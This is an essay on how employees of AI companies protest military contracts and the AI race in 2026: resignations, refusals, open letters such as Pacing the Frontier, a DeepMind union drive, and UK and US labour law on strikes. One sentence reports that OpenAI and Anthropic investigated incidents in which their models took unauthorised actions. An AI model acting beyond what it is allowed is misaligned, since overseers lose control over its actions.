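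Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 saying that the world was in "peril", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). He is almost certainly the safety researcher who left the company for poetry with the same warning in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Anyone who left Anthropic that month gave up any unvested shares, nine months before the company went public. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause training when safeguards were inadequate that month, but there is no sign that this was connected to his departure. A warning about the state of the world, however sincere, is hard for a manager or a legislator to act on.

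**Alex Turner, June 2026.** Turner tried several other measures before resigning. In January, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security had killed at least two people, he began campaigning within Google DeepMind against Google's sale of cloud services to parts of that department. He later extended the campaign to the Pentagon contract. More than 250 employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also persuaded Dean to co-sign an amicus brief, a submission to a court by someone outside the case, supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive.

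Hassabis passed Turner's proposal to policy staff. Turner (2026) writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that relatively junior people reviewed it and senior people never replied. A Google spokesperson, however, told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Google signed the contract a few weeks after Turner sent the proposal, and he found out from a group chat at 11:45 at night.

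The contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But it also states that Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions about its use, according to Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. This is why Turner thought the restrictions were worthless. He left on 9 June and published his reasons on 15 July. He had no job to go to and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He had expected to stay a few more months if Google had not signed.

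Turner answers colleagues who stay in order to steer the company by asking, "What steering?" He regards the contract as perhaps the clearest red line the company's Gemini project will ever face, and concerned employees did not obtain a single binding provision. If their influence failed there, he asks, when would it work? This is good evidence about employees' influence over military contracts at Google, but weaker evidence about their influence over decisions such as how many tests a model must pass before release, where the obstacle is a product deadline rather than the US government. Turner allows that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, though he considers the terms close to the worst he had imagined.

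Turner also believes that Dean could have stopped the contract by threatening to leave, and guesses that he never made the threat. Dean left in early August, after 27 years, to found a company with three colleagues. In a note added to *why i left google deepmind* (2026), his longer account, Turner welcomed this as honouring a pledge against autonomous weapons that Dean had signed in 2018, but conceded that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that the new company, Discovery Loop, will begin by automating large machine-learning experiments, so people who fear loss of control would hardly consider Dean's move a withdrawal of labour.

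Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. On 8 September that year he announced that he had resigned, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

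Two senior colleagues who had not resigned backed him in public. Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of the danger and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making an AI far more capable than people act as they intend. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned, and that researchers only have methods that "nudge" models towards better behaviour. Their posts were better evidence than the resignation, because Hubinger and Marks had professional reasons to keep quiet, whereas someone who has just left has a decision to justify.

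According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race on its own. O'Callahan left less than three weeks later, but stressed that the timing was a coincidence, since he had planned to leave before a backpacking trip with friends.

The cost of leaving became clearer in November. Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested. AFP (2026) reported that investors valued the company at about $1.27 trillion by the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, and that most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Ten days earlier, at Stanford University, he had called them blood money but hesitated to part with them, admitting that he liked money. People on social media mocked him, and a few days after the event he promised all the proceeds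 to AI safety organisations, though he had not yet named any. He could criticise OpenAI and keep his shares in it, which someone bound by its exit agreement in early 2024 could not safely do. He now wants to work for a non-profit and thinks that only political action will slow the companies down.

**Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, October 2026.** Liguori stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract in April, by combining sick leave with holiday. Her last day was 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), and in a farewell letter she urged her colleagues to "stay human". She wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have a net positive effect on society. Kirsch, who had resigned earlier in the month, had a narrower objection. He thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified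 military work and current models were "not robust enough" for it, according to Financial Express, citing the BBC. He also worried that Google could barely track what customers did with its systems after receiving them.

Both gave up their jobs, and Liguori also took a legal risk by speaking to the BBC despite restrictions in her employment contract. Within days Google responded that it reviews government contracts against its AI principles. The BBC reported that other employees had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Kirsch's complaint is easier for Google to address, because better tracking or more testing would meet at least part of it. Liguori would have been satisfied only if Google had given up its military customers, and perhaps much else.

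### Refuse and be fired, or resign?

In September 2026, as news of Coxon's departure spread, people concerned about AI safety argued online over whether he had chosen the better form of protest. Some thought that employees should openly refuse harmful work and let the company fire them, rather than resign. If it is hard to tell which tasks are harmful but the company as a whole is plainly doing harm, they argued, employees should refuse all work until the company stops training more powerful models.

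Defenders of refusal expect a dismissal to attract more attention than a resignation. A company that fires a respected researcher because she would not help build something dangerous has to explain itself to journalists, investors and above all her colleagues, many of whom joined because they thought the leadership conscientious. Managers who foresee this may negotiate and change something instead. Refusing rather than resigning also keeps the company from immediately replacing her with someone who has fewer scruples. And refusal is evidence that her concern is sincere, since other AI companies may be reluctant to hire someone who might stop working on principle.

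The critics replied that the company would not cooperate. An AI company can easily afford to keep one unproductive researcher. It can leave her in a post without influence, wait until she makes an embarrassing mistake and dismiss her for that. If she resigns, she chooses when and why she leaves, and she can arrange for a newspaper to cover it. Coxon was a relatively ordinary researcher, yet the Wall Street Journal reported his departure, which prompted Hubinger and Marks to make public statements. His private objections had not.

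Resignation is also easy to verify. When an employee leaves, everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can too. If she says she is staying but declining harmful work and arguing for change in meetings, outsiders cannot check her claims, and she can easily exaggerate them to herself. This difference seems to be the strongest point on either side, but its force depends on what she objects to. Colleagues, at least, can easily check whether she has declined a single identifiable project, as some Google engineers did with Project Maven. A refusal to contribute to "capabilities" is much vaguer, because nearly everything at an AI company contributes to them.

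If a safety researcher refuses safety work because she objects to the company's general direction, her managers can truthfully say that she would not do the job she was hired for. She may also look bad for drawing an enormous salary while doing nothing. Other employees may have no acceptable work to move to. O'Callahan looked for a project at Google that would not speed up AI and concluded that moving to one was practically impossible, so refusing the work would have left him with nothing else to do.

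Neither camp had much evidence about how companies treat employees who openly refuse work. One researcher recalled joining OpenAI years earlier, firmly resolved not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities, and having no trouble over it, but this person already had a reputation in the field and an unusually relaxed manager. Google's dismissal of 28 protesters in 2024 suggests that firing employees who act on principle harms a company less than defenders of refusal suppose, although those employees had staged a protest rather than simply declining a task.

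All of this concerns open refusal. An engineer who accepts a task and quietly does nothing has begun to obstruct it. Liguori's months of sick leave and holiday fall somewhere in between, since an employer who sees only an absence doesn't know what to reconsider.

An employee could refuse first and resign later. She could put her refusal in writing, name the work and the change that would satisfy her, and set a date on which she will leave if that change isn't made. That would give her managers a chance to respond and keep them from sidelining her indefinitely. It would also supply the proof that refusal alone lacks. A company can move one such person to a quiet post or do without her, but it would find that much harder if forty of her colleagues handed in the same letter.

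## Collective letters: speaking as a group

When forty engineers sign a letter objecting to a contract, their manager learns roughly how many people he might have to replace, and their job titles show him which teams would lose them. If only one engineer complained, he might suppose that she was unusual.

The signatories also learn how many people agree with them. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in a department would object openly to a contract if at least 20 others did the same. If each of the 30 has heard only two or three colleagues complain, they all keep quiet and go on thinking that few people mind. They only need to learn the number to speak up, and nobody has to change their opinion. Game theorists call it common knowledge when everyone knows how many agree and knows that the others know it too. An organiser can also promise to keep the names private until 20 people have signed, so that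 nobody has to go first.

Signing as a group also reduces each employee's risk of reprisal, because a company can easily dismiss one engineer but can hardly dismiss thousands. It can still single out the organisers.

Defenders of collective letters say that signatories persuade without coercing, because they give their reasons, leave the recipient free to ignore them, and impose nothing on the colleagues, customers or voters who disagree. But signatories may resign or stop work if management rejects their demand, and managers know this even if the letter is polite. How much pressure this adds depends on how many people sign, how hard they would be to replace and whether they would really leave.

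### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google joined as a subcontractor that September and supplied software that picked out vehicles and other objects in the footage. Most Google employees heard about it only in early 2018, from internal mailing lists and then from the press. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

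In April 2018 employees sent Pichai a letter that began by saying Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 3,000 people had signed when the letter became public, and the total later reached roughly 4,000, about 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. At least 12 people resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

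Some employees also refused work. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that a group of engineers in Google's cloud division, whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data on machines physically separate from everyone else's. The feature was separate from Maven, but Google needed it to compete for other sensitive military work. According to Bloomberg's sources, a senior executive told the engineers that Google would postpone it. The engineers had refused openly, and with thousands of colleagues protesting, they ran much less risk than someone refusing alone.

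On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. But he said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

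The signatories got Google to withdraw from the contract and adopt something close to the policy they wanted. But the data company Palantir took over the work, and Maven has since become a core system of the US military. Google's withdrawal was a real success for employees who did not want to share responsibility for drone strikes, but it did very little to keep AI out of drone warfare.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making it, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis co-wrote a blog post explaining the change, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Google's managers had made the promise on their own authority after the protest, so they could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

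### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit, even at the expense of investors.

Three days later, employees wrote to the directors that they might leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs to all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director and now said he regretted it. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

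No other letter from AI company employees has worked as quickly or as completely as the one OpenAI employees signed in 2023. Employees can use their leverage for whatever they want, and these employees used it to bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board did not trust. This defeated the board, the one body whose job was to restrain the company.

The employees had reasons beyond loyalty to support Altman. The directors had barely explained themselves, and a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal threatened a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that employees had been told the company would collapse without Altman, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

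Business Insider reported that few of the signatories wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressed to sign. A board that refused their demands might have kept more staff than the letter suggested. The pressure to sign also makes it less certain that letters show what people think. A dissenter can safely join 20 colleagues who have signed, but once 650 out of 770 have signed, someone who disagrees with the letter may sign because a missing name would be conspicuous.

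### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. The Pentagon then pressed the companies to drop their usual restrictions. Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to let the Pentagon use its AI however it wanted, or risk losing its government contracts. The Pentagon disputed Anthropic's account and argued that companies should not dictate how armed forces use a product in wartime.

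Employees at Google and OpenAI knew that the Pentagon was asking their companies to accept the terms that Anthropic had rejected. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", they accused the government of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories were trying to create common knowledge between competitors, which a petition inside one company cannot do. They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

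Their leaders had little time to respond. Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI ve Google çalışanlarından Pentagon'un yapay zeka taleplerine karşı açık mektup* reports that on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The government also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had mostly applied to Chinese firms. Within hours, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. It listed three things it would not permit, two of which matched Anthropic's, so on paper it had kept to what the signatories wanted, but it had broken the common front they were asking for.

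Employees kept signing after the deal, and there were 957 names by 4 March, according to Kim (2026) in *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*. OpenAI responded to the criticism by writing a ban on domestic surveillance into its policy. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, resigned. Employees of rival companies also backed Anthropic in court, signing in a personal capacity, which Fortune (2026) called "an unusual show of solidarity".

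### The Google letter of April 2026

Google was meanwhile negotiating over classified work. On 27 April hundreds of its employees asked Pichai to refuse all of it, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their main objection was that classified networks are air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet, so Google cannot see what anyone does with its models there. Any limits it negotiated would therefore rest on trust. In 2018 the Group of Nine had declined to build an air gap so that Google could not take on such work.

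The signatories also argued that employees should have a say because their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to prevent its worst uses. This is a good reason for management to listen to them but a weaker reason to obey them, since knowing how a model fails does not make someone an authority on national defence.

The letter had more than 580 signatories when it was first reported and soon had more than 600, from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). More than 20 were directors or vice presidents. A third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

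Google signed within hours. The Decoder reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own. Google told Business Insider that the deal only amended an existing contract. Andreas Kirsch, who would resign in October, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to work that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

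The 2018 petition succeeded and the 2026 letter failed for several reasons, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. The Maven contract was worth a few million dollars, while the market for classified AI is worth tens of billions. Refusing the Pentagon had also become dangerous, as its treatment of Anthropic had shown two months earlier. Since Google had already deleted its weapons pledge, employees could no longer accuse it of breaking one. The signatories were also a much smaller share of the company, about 0.3% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 staff, although many were the AI specialists Google would find hardest to replace.

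Some of the disappointed employees left, including a director in June (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Others, at DeepMind in London, began forming a union.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, more than 1,000 employees of competing AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. It adds that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field.

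They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

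The table combines two counts from the first day. The first comes from a copy of the public list by the programmer akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Andrew Trask made the second that evening, and Zvi Mowshowitz published it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with staff numbers that Trask had taken from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories, 28 July | Signatories, evening of 28 July | Share of staff, evening of 28 July |
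|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not counted | not counted |

The Google percentage is approximate because Trask divided the number of Google signatories by about 10,000, roughly the size of DeepMind, but some of them work elsewhere in Google. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

The total rose from 1,134 in the first of these counts to 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote the next day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives 1,273 for 30 July, and the programmer Simon Willison gave 1,324 for 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

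So many people were able to sign partly because the text commits them to little. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in an essay previewed in the London Review of Books' *From the next issue*, describes open letters as monuments to compromise. They contain either a minimal statement that everybody can accept or, worse in her view, a maximal one that nobody fully believes. *Pacing the Frontier* is the minimal kind. Danny Sawyer, who works at Google, commented that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

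Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, welcomed the statement but criticized it for "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research runs out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him on the merits, but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

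Signatories can avoid part of this trade-off by also speaking separately. In *Harper's Letter*, the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi (2020) discussed an open letter defending free debate, signed by more than 150 prominent people. He thought they might have had more effect if each had written an essay for a different audience at around the same time. *Pacing the Frontier* took a middle course, printing personal comments from about 70 signatories under the common text. Some are much blunter than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

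### What a letter resists when the employer endorses it

Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic said it supported the statement and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. If a company's chief executive has signed the letter, it is unclear whom its employees are resisting.

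One answer is that they are resisting the race itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would each rather both slow down than both race. Each still does better by racing, because it gains the lead if its rival slows and at least keeps up if its rival races. So they both race, although neither wants that result. An engineer who petitions her own manager is asking him to let the rival take the lead. It makes more sense for her to petition a government that can bind both companies, and her manager can consistently join her.

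This explanation assumes that the executives mean what they sign. An executive who intended to race anyway could also have signed, because the statement required nothing of his company that year. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Tim Scott (2026) complains more broadly that two letters from the AI industry that seem to contradict each other point towards the same future. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* indeed did not ask for any change in who owns or runs the companies.

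Employees can still use the endorsement against their employers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps create "common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate, and that he would like them to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. A signatory at OpenAI or Anthropic can now quote the company's own statement to her managers and ask what they have designed so far.

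Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, 267 (about 24%) were anonymous. The share was higher in letters that criticised employers. It was a third in Google's April letter and, according to The Hill, six of 13 in a 2024 letter asking AI companies to let staff speak publicly about risks. Endorsement seems to have reduced the fear of being identified without removing it, although people may withhold their names for other reasons, such as avoiding online abuse.

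Two readers commenting on Mowshowitz's article disagreed about whether a government would listen to such a letter. One thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as the OpenAI staff's letter did in 2023, but that Washington would not hand decisions about a military technology to an international body. He compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little political influence. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that they find such letters very useful, because they know they cannot judge the technology themselves and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

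The physicists' best-known attempt was a petition that Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, circulated in July 1945 at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. About 70 people signed it, asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Secrecy rules prevented them from appealing to the public, so they sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, held it until August, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

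The AI employees had advantages that Szilard lacked, since newspapers reported their statement within a day and no general could withhold it. But they too were asking a government to restrain a technology it wanted for its own purposes, and like the Chicago physicists, they asked after doing much of the work. They could have threatened to stop work collectively, which the physicists could scarcely have done in wartime, but their statement made no such threat.

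Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to the letter. Both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions, which would have been reason enough to pause. Both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

The first day's signatories include Jacob Coxon, Robert O'Callahan, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori. Within three months, all four had announced their resignations. Coxon's employer had endorsed the statement and its chief executive had signed it, but Coxon's job was still to help train the next model.

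## Strikes and unions: stopping work together

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could go back to building models the next day, and their employers lost nothing. Managers can ignore a letter for as long as they like. A strike causes the employer losses every day until the two sides settle, so managers have to weigh those growing losses against what they would lose by giving in.

Strikers lose money too, because employers don't normally pay them. A researcher at an AI company can live on her savings for much longer than a cleaner can, but a strike may also lower the value of her shares.

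Staff at Google DeepMind have considered a research strike, which would hold up improvements to core products such as the Gemini assistant, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Gemini would keep answering questions, but its next version would be late. A research strike suits employees who fear losing control of AI, because each week of it delays what they fear, even if management never gives in. For employees who object to military contracts, the strike achieves something only if management gives in, because the Pentagon could keep using the current version.

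### Gourevitch on the right to strike

Strikers make the unusual claim that they can stop doing a job and still keep it. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch defends this by pointing out that most workers can quit any particular job but still need to work, so they have to accept some employer's authority. This leaves them open to exploitation, and a strike lets them resist that exploitation without quitting.

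*The Right to Strike* (2018) focuses mainly on the worst-off workers. If supermarket cashiers strike and the manager hires substitutes by the afternoon, the cashiers need coercive tactics to have a reasonable chance of winning. These include mass pickets, in which a crowd blocks the entrance, and sit-downs, in which strikers occupy the workplace. Such tactics violate the owner's property rights and the substitutes' freedom to take a job. *Radicalizing Rights* (2022) sets out the resulting dilemma for liberal democracies: either the right to strike is ineffective, or the liberties that strikers violate do not have priority.

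Gourevitch gives priority to the strike. He argues that the legal protection of property and contract is part of what makes these workers vulnerable, so it cannot be a reason to forbid them to resist. He concludes that they may use some coercive tactics, even unlawful ones. In a Boston Review exchange, he included "even sabotage" among these tactics.

This argument applies poorly to AI researchers, who are among the best-paid employees in the world. Many of them could stop working altogether. They also don't need picket lines, because their employers would struggle to replace them. An engineer who cited Gourevitch to justify occupying a data centre would be relying on an argument about people much worse off than she is.

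*The Right to Strike and Contestatory Citizenship* gives her a better basis for an ordinary strike. It grounds the right to strike in freedom from forced labour, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Rich and poor people both have these freedoms, which justify stopping work together and saying why, but don't obviously justify preventing anyone else from working.

### Demands beyond pay

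Even a peaceful strike puts pressure on people, and critics object more strongly when its purpose is to change company policy. Researchers who strike for higher pay cost the owners some money, but those who strike to make Google stop working with the Pentagon are trying to settle a question that also concerns customers, soldiers and voters, who have no part in the negotiations.

The Evatt Foundation, an Australian research institute, distinguishes two kinds of political strike. It defends strikes against a government's economic and social policy because such policy affects workers' own interests. Ideological strikes have less to do with those interests, and the foundation links the right to hold them to citizens' rights to take part in politics and to protest. But a right to protest is a right to be heard, and a one-day stoppage is enough for that. It is much less clear that the right covers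 a strike that continues until the other side gives in.

Defenders of strikes can reply that strikers take nothing that belongs to anyone else, since a company doesn't own its employees' future work. If each employee may resign over a contract, surely they may all stop work at once. But strikers set a condition for their return, and some conditions are harder to defend than others. An engineer who refuses to work until she is excused from building targeting software is bargaining over her own labour. If she demands that Google stop selling to an army altogether, she is also bargaining over work that her colleagues may be happy to do. The DeepMind employees have made both kinds of demand.

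### The DeepMind union

Before resigning from DeepMind, Liguori joined an effort to form what would be the first union at a company building the most advanced models. In April 2026, as reports spread that Google was close to a Pentagon deal, DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on whether to seek recognition, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. An employer that recognises a union agrees to bargain with it as the representative of a group of staff.

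Of the union members who voted, 98% were in favour. This is poor evidence of what DeepMind's staff as a whole think, because people who have already joined a union usually want one. Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) noted that there had been no vote among employees in general. Votes of that kind can go very differently. At the games company Rockstar, 75.3% of the British staff who voted in November 2026 rejected recognition, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026).

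In May the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them for at least 1,000 staff at DeepMind's London office. The employees wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- the return of the 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

A DeepMind developer told The National that staff would discuss a research strike if management ignored the union (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

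Google refused to recognise the unions on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. Under UK rules, the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, and the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee if the talks failed (Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026)). The committee can order an employer to recognise a union.

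The unions applied to the committee on 12 November for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The CWU complained that Google had left the talks to its personnel department, while DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind's upcoming union ballot would cover 1,200 staff. The union wins if more people vote for it than against. Recognition cases can be slow. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) ended the case a year later without recognition.

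A victory would also give the employees less than they want. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers argue staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The law largely supports the managers. When the committee orders recognition, the employer normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for bargaining on only those three. Google could agree to discuss an ethics body, but a ballot would not oblige it to.

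The employees would therefore need leverage as well as recognition, and they seem to have plenty of leverage. DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years, according to Steinhorn, and its personnel department worries about people leaving. Other current and former Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had reduced their leverage since 2018. Both accounts may be right, since a shortage of top researchers does not give the rest of the staff leverage.

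So far the research strike has only been threatened. Liguori told Steinhorn that the companies could not afford strikes, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike." In late 2026, supporters of organising at other AI companies were also still discussing strikes as an option for employees.

### British law

British employees need a union to stop work with legal protection. If they walk out without one, they break their contracts. An employee who refuses a single task usually breaks her contract too, and may lose more than the pay for that task. In the 1980s a housing officer at a London council joined his colleagues in refusing to answer councillors' enquiries, while doing the rest of his job. The enquiries amounted to a few hours' work, but the council had warned staff that it would not accept partial work. In 1989 the Court of Appeal decided that the council owed him no pay for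 the whole period of the refusal.

Employees who sign a joint letter don't break their contracts if it gives away no secrets, but British law has no general protection for those who sign one outside a union. They have to rely on the ordinary rules against unfair dismissal or, in some cases, whistleblower law.

A union can change this by holding a ballot. Members usually vote separately on a strike and on "action short of a strike", such as refusing overtime or working to rule. When journalists at the BBC voted in November 2026, 79% supported a strike and 91% supported action short of one, according to MediaNews' *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia*. Since February 2026 a union has had to give the employer ten days' notice, and a successful ballot has allowed action for 12 months. If the union follows the rules, the employer cannot sue it for persuading members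 to break their contracts and cannot fairly dismiss members for taking part. The employer does not have to recognise the union for any of this to apply, so the CWU could ballot its DeepMind members on a research strike now.

But the law protects industrial action only in a *trade dispute*, which must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. In 1977 a union at the BBC threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final from reaching South Africa, because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, added that it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. A judge in a later House of Lords case doubted that a union could turn a political quarrel into a trade dispute by recasting it as a demand for a contract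 term.

The DeepMind employees' demand that Google stop supplying two armed forces looks like the threat over the cup final. Their demand for a right to refuse projects looks like the clause Denning described. If the CWU called a research strike, Google would probably ask a court to stop it, and the union would have to show that the dispute was mainly about the right to refuse. That would be difficult because the union's publicity puts the military contracts first.

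### American law

American employees have some protection even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects concerted activity "for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". In 1959 seven machinists with no union walked out of a Baltimore factory because the heating had failed on a bitterly cold day, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court ruled three years later that the Act protected them.

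The Act can protect a *group letter* in the same way if it concerns the employees' own conditions, even if they send it to a legislature or a newspaper. But employees can lose this protection by attacking the company's product. In 1953, the Supreme Court decided that a television station in North Carolina could fire technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets that criticised its programmes without mentioning the dispute. AI employees who tell the public that their company's model is dangerous, without connecting this to their own working conditions, are in a similar position.

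*Refusing particular tasks* is riskier than stopping work completely. When employees together choose which duties to perform while drawing their pay, the labour board and the courts call it a partial strike, and an employer may generally fire them for it. Researchers who stopped all work over their conditions would usually be protected, but they would normally lose that protection if they refused only to improve Gemini and kept doing the rest of their work. In Britain, action that meets the ballot rules can be protected in either case.

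There is an exception for people who stop work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions, but it concerns danger at the place of work. Courts have also wanted objective evidence of that danger. The possibility that a model will kill everyone years from now doesn't make the office where it is built abnormally dangerous.

A *full strike* over working conditions is lawful, and the employer may not fire people for joining it. But since a 1938 Supreme Court decision, employers have been free to hire permanent replacements. Replaced strikers must still be considered for vacancies, but they cannot demand their old jobs back as soon as the strike ends. If the strike was against the employer's own breach of labour law, however, the employer has to take them back.

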